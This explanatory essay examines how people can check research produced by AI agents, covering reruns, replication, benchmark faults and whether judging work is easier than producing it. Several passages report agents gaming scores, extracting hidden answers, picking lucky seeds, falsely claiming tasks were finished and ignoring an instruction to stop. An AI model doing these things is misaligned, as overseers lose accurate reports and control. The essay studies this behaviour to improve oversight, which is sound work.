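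This calculation assumes that the planted copies resemble the real ones. If the engineer planted word-for-word duplicates, but copies on the web differ in their dates and advertisements, the test is weak evidence of the filter's real miss rate. The agent must hand over the program, the tests and the software they run on. An overseer can then add inputs the agent has not seen.

To rerun an experiment, the overseer also needs the data, the settings and the seed, which is the starting number the program uses to generate all the random choices in training, such as the order of the texts. With the same seed the program should make the same choices, although some hardware still introduces small differences.

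If a rerun returns the reported number, that number came from this code and this data, which rules out invented figures, typing errors and missing files. A bug or a lucky seed would produce the same number again, so the rerun does not rule out either. Running the same code with several new seeds shows whether the result depended on a lucky seed, but it takes more computing time.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that in some fields more than half of computational results fail to reproduce even when the original data and code are available. The files may omit a processing step, for example, or need a library version that no longer exists. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark that covers 12 research areas, sets a useful standard for submissions. An agent must submit all the code for building models, running simulations and analysing results, with a single script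 that starts everything. The evaluators then run the package from scratch.

Replicating an experiment requires a description exact enough for someone to rebuild it without the original code. A successful replication largely rules out a bug as the explanation for the original result, but a failed one is harder to interpret. The original finding may be wrong, the second team may have made a mistake, or the description may have left out a setting that mattered. A successful replication can also be misleading if both teams use the same flawed test questions, or if the same model writes both versions and misreads the task in the same way.

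### Held-out data and expert reading

Ding and colleagues put scores on held-out data (examples kept back for final scoring) in the same tier as executable tests, because a program computes the score and an agent can hardly raise it without doing the task. The score estimates how well a method works on new examples from the same source, but only if nobody has used the held-out data to choose between versions. The two research systems that Luo and colleagues studied had used it that way.

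The agent therefore has to hand over a finished model or program before anyone opens the data, and ideally the overseer keeps the data. Even then, the score measures only the outcome. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent that stumbled on a good result through an unprincipled search gets the same score as one that reached it by reasoning.

Expert reading covers questions that no program can settle, such as whether a comparison was fair or a problem was worth studying. First Proof, a February 2026 challenge in which eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems, gives some idea of how well expert reading works. When the mathematicians tried leading AI systems on the problems, the systems produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

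Expert verdicts can also change. OpenAI submitted its own attempts at the First Proof problems and, after consulting experts, believed that at least six had a high chance of being correct. Other mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". Newer models have since overtaken those systems, but their proofs are no easier to check.

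After the October release, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of the manuscripts. He found only seven relevant, and one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, a colleague wrote. Experts need a write-up they can follow and, if the claim rests on experiments, the code and logs as well.

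### One claim in four parts

A typical result in AI research might read "method A beats method B by 3 points because it reduces overfitting". Overfitting is when a model learns peculiarities of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. The quoted result contains four claims, and each needs a different check. Suppose both methods answered the same 1,000 test questions.

| Part of the claim | Checks that can establish it | What the agent must hand over |
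|---|---|---|
| The number: A scored 73 per cent and B scored 70 | A test of the scoring program, and a rerun with the same seed | Code, data, settings and seeds |
| The comparison: A is better than B at this task | New seeds, equal tuning, held-out questions, replication | All runs of both methods, with the answer to each question |
| The generality: A is also better elsewhere | Measurements on new datasets and other models | A fixed version of each method |
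| The explanation: A wins because it reduces overfitting | An experiment that changes the amount of overfitting | Scores on the training data, and a way to vary the suspected cause |

The scores are the easiest part of the output to check. An engineer can test the scoring program on a few answers whose marks are known, then rerun the experiment to see whether it produces 73 and 70 again.

An overseer who sees only the totals, "73 against 70", cannot tell how easily chance could produce the lead. Questions that both methods got right or both got wrong don't show which is better, so the overseer also needs to know how many questions each method alone got right. Suppose A alone was right on 65 questions and B alone on 35. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 280 tries. If the counts were instead 215 and 185, A would still lead by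 30 questions, or 3 points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

The uneven split still comes from only one trained model per method. Another seed might reverse the result, so the team should train each method several times. The agent must also have treated both methods equally. If it tried forty settings for A but only the default settings for B, A's lead may reflect the extra tuning. A rerun would repeat this unfairness, but a replication that gives both methods the same number of attempts would remove it.

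Showing that A is better in general requires data from other sources, so held-out questions from the original source do not help. If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, A would win on all five new datasets only one time in 32. However, the researchers must choose the datasets before seeing the results, and the datasets must differ in ways that matter. Five tests of school mathematics would not show that A is better for programming.

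Checking the explanation takes a new experiment. Suppose both methods score 95 per cent on their training examples. On new questions, A's score is then 22 points lower and B's is 25 points lower, which fits the claim that A overfits less. If A instead scored 98 per cent on its training examples, both scores would drop by 25 points, and it would look as though A simply learns more. But the smaller drop in the first case could also be a side effect. For example, A might adjust the model in smaller steps during training, and these might also help in some other way.

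A better test would reduce overfitting in both methods by some other means, such as far more training data. If the explanation is right, A's lead should shrink, because there is less overfitting left for A to prevent. If the lead stays at 3 points, the explanation is probably wrong, even though the number and the comparison are still correct.

Ding and colleagues describe the same problem in automated laboratories. An agent can follow a correct procedure and obtain a genuine measurement but give an unsupported explanation of the result, and the equipment will not detect this. The problem also arises when AI systems search for equations that fit data. Good predictions on held-out data show that an equation fits, but several different equations may fit equally well, so the data cannot determine which one is the true law.

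### What research systems release

The checks above are possible only if the overseer has the right files. In the audit by Ding and colleagues, 20 of the 24 systems (83 per cent) release their code to the public, 17 release their prompts, and nine (38 per cent) release seeds or execution records. Only nine systems report any method of checking whether their results are new.

For 11 of the 20 systems with public code, an outsider can read the code and perhaps run it, but has neither the seeds nor the records needed to retrace a particular run. If the outsider's result differs from the published one, it is hard to tell whether chance or a mistake caused the difference. The few chemistry and materials science systems in the audit do not explain the low share of systems that release seeds or records, because only eight of the 19 systems for AI and machine learning (42 per cent) release them.

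One person did the main coding, and a second independently coded ten of the systems to test how repeatable the labels were. The two agreed 90 per cent of the time on what the systems had released, but only 60 per cent on how a system checks novelty and 50 per cent on how autonomous it is. The second person read only the abstracts, which rarely mention details such as released code or seeds, so the low agreement may be due as much to the abstracts as to the labels. No one has yet checked the first person's coding with a second full reading. Ding and colleagues present the novelty figure as a rough indication.

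They also did not try to run the released code, so the share of systems with working code may be lower than 83 per cent. These are public systems, though. An AI company could keep every seed and log from its own pipeline and give them to its own overseers, or to a government institute, without publishing anything.

### How well agents reproduce papers

Independent tests support Anthropic's report that agents have become good at rerunning published work. In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent must install the software that a paper's code needs, run the code and answer questions about the results. GPT-5 scored 26.7 per cent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), using a software framework made for this benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best agent had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and the next four had each missed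 one. The versions differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

The result also held in other fields, where two agents solved all 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. In a small randomised experiment, people working with an agent reproduced papers in less than half the time it took people working alone.

These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4, at the same reasoning setting, solved 94.9 per cent of the tasks in one framework and 51.3 per cent in another. An agent's failure to reproduce a result therefore does not show that the result is wrong. The agent's stated confidence does not help either. Over repeated runs of five agents, the average success rate was 93 per cent but the average stated confidence was 32 per cent, and none of the agents distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones better than chance.

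A perfect score on CORE-Bench also partly reflects which projects it includes. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* points out that the benchmark draws on a platform whose projects tend to be reproducible already. An overseer doesn't know in advance whether a project can be reproduced, so they need an agent that reports failure correctly. REPRO-BENCH, which the paper also describes, is closer to this situation because it includes social science papers that reproduce badly, and agents must rate each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4.

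Rebuilding an experiment without its code is much harder. *PRBench* (March 2026) gave agents 30 tasks based on published physics papers. The best system scored 34 per cent, and no agent completed any task from start to finish. The agents understood the methods moderately well but consistently failed to reproduce the data accurately. Stronger models have appeared since, and physics simulations differ from AI experiments, so the score may understate what agents can now do in AI research.

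PaperBench tests replication in machine learning by asking agents to rebuild the results of leading papers from scratch. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that one full evaluation of PaperBench's 20 tasks costs about $832, which makes repeated measurement expensive. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests replication in social science. It does not supply the new data a replication needs, so an agent cannot succeed just by rerunning an old program.

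### When the benchmark is wrong

All of these scores depend on the benchmark marking answers correctly. Nadgir and colleagues examined the logs of agents on CORE-Bench Hard, which originally had 45 tasks. They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong reference answers, badly formed questions and tasks that nobody could solve. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the project instead of running the experiment.

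These faults would have been hard to find when agents were weaker, because a weak agent fails a task whether or not the reference answer is correct, and does not get far enough to find a shortcut. Once agents succeed at nearly everything, each remaining failure is worth examining, since the benchmark may be at fault. But Nadgir and colleagues caution that reading logs will not reveal every fault, because reviewers have to decide what to look for and some problems show up only in particular runs.

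Similar problems have been reported in other benchmarks, including incorrect grading in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and impossible tasks in SWE-bench, which tests them on real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a selected subset of SWE-bench. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That share does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models found difficult, but it means that at least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, were faulty.

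Errors on this scale can reverse a comparison. Suppose the reference answers are wrong for 30 of the 1,000 questions on which A beat B by 3 points. The benchmark has leaked into A's training text, so A gives the wrong reference answer each time, while B answers correctly. With correct marking, A would score 70 per cent and B 73. A would still come out ahead in a rerun, with new seeds, or in a replication on the same questions. To find the errors, somebody would have to work through the questions on which A and B disagree.

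## Which parts resist checking, and why?

Suppose the filtering project passes every check described so far: the filter removes copies, the runs reproduce, another team gets the same two-point gain with its own code, and somebody has corrected the answers to the test questions. The research lead still has to decide whether the project asked a useful question and whether the test measures the mathematical ability the company wants. No program can settle those questions, nor whether the gain would last in a much larger model and, if it did, whether it would justify changing the next model's training text.

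### Judgements that remain after the tests

The choice of question is hard to check because nobody sees the results of the projects they did not run. A team that spent the same month adding better textbooks to the training text might have gained five points, but no one could learn this from the filtering project's records. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a whole body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the tasks that people supervise badly.

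The mathematics test is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly. If it contains only short problems, a model could gain two points without getting any better at long proofs. The gap between the proxy and the property is often wider in safety research. Researchers want to know how a model will behave in situations where it could do serious harm, but they can't put it in one to find out. Instead they give it honesty tests or study weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from the results.

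Somebody must also judge how far a result generalizes. The project's ten models were small, and a large model might learn the same mathematics with or without the copies. The team could train models of three sizes and extrapolate the trend, but the company's next model would still fall outside the range they had measured.

Judgements like these also occur inside tasks that look well defined. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent searches for ways to make a model misbehave. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might elicit them, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. Most of these choices probably matter little, but an overseer who wants to check only the important ones has to work out which they are.

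### One set of logs, three estimates

One of these choices can change a measurement more than twentyfold. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

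The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR then had to decide how to count those attempts.

The way a tester counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the cheating attempts are excluded and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. This length is therefore beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure and within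 it if cheating counts as success.

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 3 of 10, or 30% | about 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours |
| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | over 270 hours |

Each way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for an answer it reached by a shortcut. Ignoring such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work.

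All three estimates come from the same logs, so rerunning the analysis can't show which is right. METR considered none of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on METR's judgement of which other evidence to trust, and the other test scores came from OpenAI, the company under evaluation.

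METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour of this kind, because this suggested that the company would notice more serious problems too. But METR added that it could become more concerned if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since the company might then be failing to detect the problems. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean either that models were behaving better or that OpenAI was missing more of their misbehaviour.

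### When approval does not show correctness

People judge some fuzzy tasks well. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues focus on the fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard-to-supervise tasks.

Adding reviewers does not correct an error that most of them are likely to make. Suppose 25 people independently review an explanation, and each has a 30 per cent chance of misjudging it. The majority will be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. But if the explanation is of a kind that misleads most people, and each reviewer's chance of error is 70 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

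Human researchers also make errors of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents' errors are likely to be harder to spot, partly because their results share hidden assumptions, as the ten safety studies did. They also give several reasons that apply to a single piece of work.

Some errors are hard to catch because developers train agents on human approval. Training discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch half of the total, 90 obvious and 10 subtle. If training removes as many of each kind as the reviewers caught, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain. Equally skilled reviewers will now catch about 18 of those 100. The work has improved, but reviewers who still think they catch half will believe that 18 errors have slipped through, when the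 true number is 82.

Some evidence supports the first part of this argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and agents that oversell incomplete work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) attributes such behaviour mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training, and does not consider it intentional sabotage. This explanation is the author's expectation, not an experimental result.

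*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes agents working on an open-ended task whose results a language model graded. The agents resubmitted identical work because the grader's verdict varied by chance, and they ignored an instruction to stop. As with the thirty filters, more attempts gave them more chances to succeed by luck.

In another run, the agents immediately reached the maximum score on the measure they were supposed to improve, and spent the rest of their time designing new measures and improving their results on those. Such measures can have hidden flaws, but the result was correct and useful. According to the same account, the best runs are generally those in which agents do not make the score their first priority.

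These cases show that agents can present bad work as good, but not that reviewers miss agents' errors more often than human errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the agents' errors are relatively easy to catch now.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for covert misbehaviour as "scheming_test.py", a name the tested model can see. A reviewer might not think to check for this, although it is trivial to fix. The example is hypothetical, and a hurried programmer could easily have made some of the real errors, such as dividing by the wrong dimension of the grid in the weather program.

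The volume of work is a better-supported explanation, because AI companies already report more output than people can review. Hurried reviewers are likely to miss more errors, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. But volume would cause the same problem if people had produced all the work, and it doesn't make any particular error harder to recognise.

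Finally, future research may depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all. This prediction concerns systems much more capable than today's and is supported only by argument. An AI system might also introduce errors on purpose, which would make them even harder to find.

A direct test would compare how often reviewers miss errors in agents' work and in human work on the same problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a suitable kind of problem, one that specialists can judge reliably but other people cannot. Specialists would supply the right answers, and non-specialists would act as the reviewers.

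### Three kinds of research

These difficulties affect some kinds of research more than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a clear quantitative measure, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet. Much capabilities research is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users.

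Ordinary empirical science also involves fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them, because they can usually test the predictions of a disputed interpretation and can settle some disputes with mathematics. Fields without these aids do worse. His examples are neuroscience, where researchers have limited experimental access to the brain, and economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments.

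In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements persist for a long time. In alignment, this kind of work includes identifying possible dangers, setting overall strategy and writing safety cases. Conceptual work can later become testable, as some early theories about how models might deceive their developers did once models were capable enough.

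Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the first two kinds. Companies also want to automate biology and other sciences, so they have a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems. He expects automated empirical research to help with conceptual work as well, for example by running many experiments on evaluation methods. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good at alignment research as the best human experts without needing a major conceptual advance that they cannot test.

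He acknowledges limits to his optimism. Methods from other sciences may arrive too late, and mistakes in those sciences may do less harm. Even for a system at the level of human experts, somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into a risk assessment, which is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise this last step more. An experiment on a current model may be excellent empirical science, but inferring what it implies about a more capable model still takes fuzzy judgement.

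Researchers can sometimes make conceptual work easier to evaluate by finding a way to measure it. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that they have done so in several areas. One example is "performance gap recovered", which measures how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 60 per cent on a task, and the strong model would score 90 if it trained on correct answers. If it instead scores 80 after training on the supervisor's flawed answers, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or about 67 per cent.

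This figure is easy to check, but researchers can calculate it only for tasks where they have the correct answers. They want to use the method on tasks where nobody has the answers, so they have to judge whether success on the first kind of task carries over to the second, and that judgment is harder to check.

Leike concedes that his team spent much of 2025 working on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He doubts that this will block automation, because decisions that call for research taste take up very little of his team's time. Agents could also try many ideas and replicate the most interesting findings many times. Replication would remove lucky results but would not reveal a bad proxy. Quick decisions can also be important, since a team can choose the wrong question in an afternoon and then waste a month of agents' work on it.

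### Claims that are unsafe to test

Some claims have a decisive test that is too dangerous to run. Charlie Griffin, a researcher at AISI, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), which he says mostly distils earlier work. For example, a trial on patients shows directly whether a drug works, but a patient may die. A petri dish experiment avoids that risk but may not predict what happens in a person.

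For capabilities research, a developer can often move gradually from low-risk tests with indirect feedback to riskier ones with more direct feedback. Griffin gives the example of an AI system trained to make money. Its developers could first reward it for profits in a virtual trading account, then in a real one, and then for raising the value of a company by any legal means. Even at the last step, a company could probably survive several failures and learn from them.

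There may be no safe way to test the most important alignment claims directly. To test whether a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) is safe, a company would have to deploy it, and if it proved unsafe, there might be no second attempt. Safer alternatives include asking people whether the research looks good, but people can approve of research that is wrong.

Not every claim about safety resists checking. Leike reports that one kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests after fairly simple changes to training, and that the company learns from millions of people using its models. He calls this working "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

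Griffin thinks the dispute depends partly on how much each model differs from the last. One reader replied that progress has so far been rapid but very continuous, with frequent releases that keep the gaps between models small. If that continues, evidence from one model should remain a fairly good guide to the next. It would no longer be a good guide after a sudden jump in ability, and the company might not know about the jump until it had trained the new model.

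### Is judging work easier than producing it?

Much of the hope for overseeing automated research rests on the idea that people can judge work they could not have produced. Leike argued this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), when he was at OpenAI. Football fans can see who is winning even if they can't play at that level, and a buyer can compare two phones without being able to build either. Employers spend far less time assessing employees' work than the employees spend doing it.

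His closest example to research is NeurIPS, a large AI conference that had two committees review the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject 77 per cent of the papers.

Agreement of 77 per cent is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it looks. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees choosing at random would then agree 62.5 per cent of the time, because they would usually both reject. With 77 per cent agreement, they would disagree on 23 papers in every 100. Each committee would accept 11.5 papers that the other rejected, which is almost half of the 25 it accepted. Reviewers do much better than chance, but an overseer would not want to base a safety decision on one such verdict. Agreement also does not show that the reviewers were right.

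John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more sceptical. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, his best guess is that he and Paul Christiano, who has worked on ways of supervising advanced AI, differ mainly because Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy.

Computer science has a clear counterexample to the principle that checking work is easier than doing it. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. The familiar examples that support the principle, such as checking a solution to an equation, come from a class of problems that mathematicians define by how easy their solutions are to check. Everyday examples may be selected in a similar way, because people tend to delegate work when they can tell whether it was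 done well.

Defenders of the principle reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it is unclear whether an agent's program halts, the overseer can ask for a plainer one. The overseer also doesn't have to find each fault alone, because a fault is often easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out.

This reply works well for code, although Leike accepts that a company may have to throw away a correct program because nobody can explain why it works. The reply works less well for conclusions. If an agent claims that the filter will help a model a hundred times larger, the overseer can ask for a clearer argument, but no rewording will make the claim obvious.

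Claims that something never happens are especially hard to check. A single harmful answer disproves the claim that a model never gives one, but no number of good answers can prove it. As with the planted copies, a clean record only puts a probable upper limit on the failure rate. A model that fails 0.3 per cent of the time would pass 1,000 independent tests about one time in twenty, yet it would fail about 3,000 times in a million conversations.

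The two sides partly agree. Sceptics accept that many useful properties are easy to check, and that checking for them is easier than producing work that has them. Leike accepts that the principle that checking is easier than producing fails for some tasks. Signing one's own name is easier than verifying the signature, and buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether a product works without expensive laboratory equipment. He also doubts that checking code is easier than writing it if the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. He says his examples do not prove that the principle holds for alignment research.

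But he adds that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, since someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. The remaining disagreement is about which kind of claim matters most for safety. Leike's view is well supported for claims that can be tested quickly and safely. His examples offer much less support for it when the claims are predictions about systems that don't yet exist, because in most of those examples somebody eventually finds out who was right.

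### Why experiments alone leave the assurance to people

According to an argument known as "automation collapse", the hard part of the work remains even if a company tries to avoid judging difficult research by letting agents invent safety methods and keeping whichever does best in experiments.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 ways of training a model to be honest, and the company adopts the one that scores highest on an honesty test. The company doesn't have to understand the winning method, but it needs a reason to believe that the highest score indicates an honest model rather than one that has only learned to do well on this test. It also needs a reason to believe that the score is still meaningful after agents have searched through 1,000 methods to raise it. If the company checks the agents' work only by experiment, people have to supply both reasons.

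The whole arrangement of agents, search and test is then a safety method that people designed, and it needs the same scrutiny as one they designed without AI. It may still be useful, because the agents may find a good method much faster than people could. If people understand why the honesty test can withstand such a search, they may also be able to use that understanding to design a simpler method directly, with fewer automated steps to analyse.

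Alternatively, agents could supply the reasons as well, and people could check the reasoning along with the experimental results. Agents could then contribute to the assurance itself, but people would have to judge conceptual work, which Carlsmith thinks is the kind they have the weakest record of judging. The company would need to decide beforehand what standard of evidence to demand and who is competent to apply it.

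## How often is AI-produced research wrong, and who notices?

The error rate of AI-produced research depends on the agents' task and on how hard someone looked for mistakes. In studies from 2026, agents did well on problems with a numerical score, although they sometimes raised the score without solving the problem. On open questions, experts rejected the agents' papers or found that little remained of the claimed gains.

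### Problems with a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The experiment scored their methods by performance gap recovered, where 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher and 1 means matching a model trained on correct answers. On the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

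Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. If the weak teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and ideal training would give 90 per cent, these scores would mean accuracies of about 67 and 89 per cent. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

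The comparison was uneven because the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace, but they acknowledge that unlimited scoring let the agents use the test set to choose between versions. Some of the 0.97 may therefore be luck, as with the thirty filters.

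The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of half a point was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not got good enough initial judgements from the model, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

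The agents gamed the score in several ways. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct. In coding, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which is a sensible way to judge a program but doesn't show how to learn from a weak teacher. They also repeatedly picked lucky random seeds and extracted some of the correct answers from the scoring service.

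None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked one, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues describe the tricks but do not explain how they noticed them. The usual safeguard is to test a method on harder questions to check whether it generalises. That would not have been enough, because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also scored well on the harder questions. The researchers concluded that others should test such methods on entirely new datasets.

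Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents less room for such tricks. They chose ten known failures of language models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and disqualified any method that significantly damaged its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

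A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so raising a model from 60 to 80 per cent would score 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A very low score on one benchmark pulls the geometric mean down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.04 have an ordinary average of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.22. If a method made no progress on one benchmark, its geometric mean would be zero.

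For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly still worked when tested with Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

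Anthropic's team does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so any valid improvement from the agents would beat the human ideas there. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in alignment. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

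An AI monitor then read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed those it flagged and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent of the total. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. Others had built training data that imitated a benchmark or had disguised a forbidden step in their plans. The team reported none of the 39 methods, and only one, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure. The 2.4 per cent excludes any cheating that the monitor missed.

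The team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version it produced scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The comparison probably overstates the agent's performance, because the agent had tuned its method on the same audit. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that nobody can score. They also note that they did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

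Even a simple score can require human interpretation. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable, a newer Anthropic model, cut it to 1.828 seconds with a legitimate new technique. But it also violated the intent of the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to do substantial regrading to isolate the real gain.

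### Open questions judged by people who had answered them

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, introduces the "shadow evaluation" to test agents on research that has no score. An agent tackles the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

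One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when the character of the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate allowance of GPU time for experiments. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

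The agents had little trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their early ideas resembled the authors' first approaches, but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

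Viet Nguyen, an author of the original detector paper, objected most strongly to the agent's conclusion that no signal from inside the model could work. The agent had based this on trying several such signals and finding that none worked, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. He also recognised that the contribution of the agent's paper repeated part of what earlier papers had done. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, pointed out that its main personality traits looked hand-picked and that one of its measures might be circular.

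An ordinary reviewer could easily have missed the most serious of these problems. The detector paper reported a negative result with many robustness checks and caveats, which looks like careful science. Knowing how many other approaches exist helps a reviewer see that the agent gave up too early. NeurIPS, the conference both original papers were written for, asks reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

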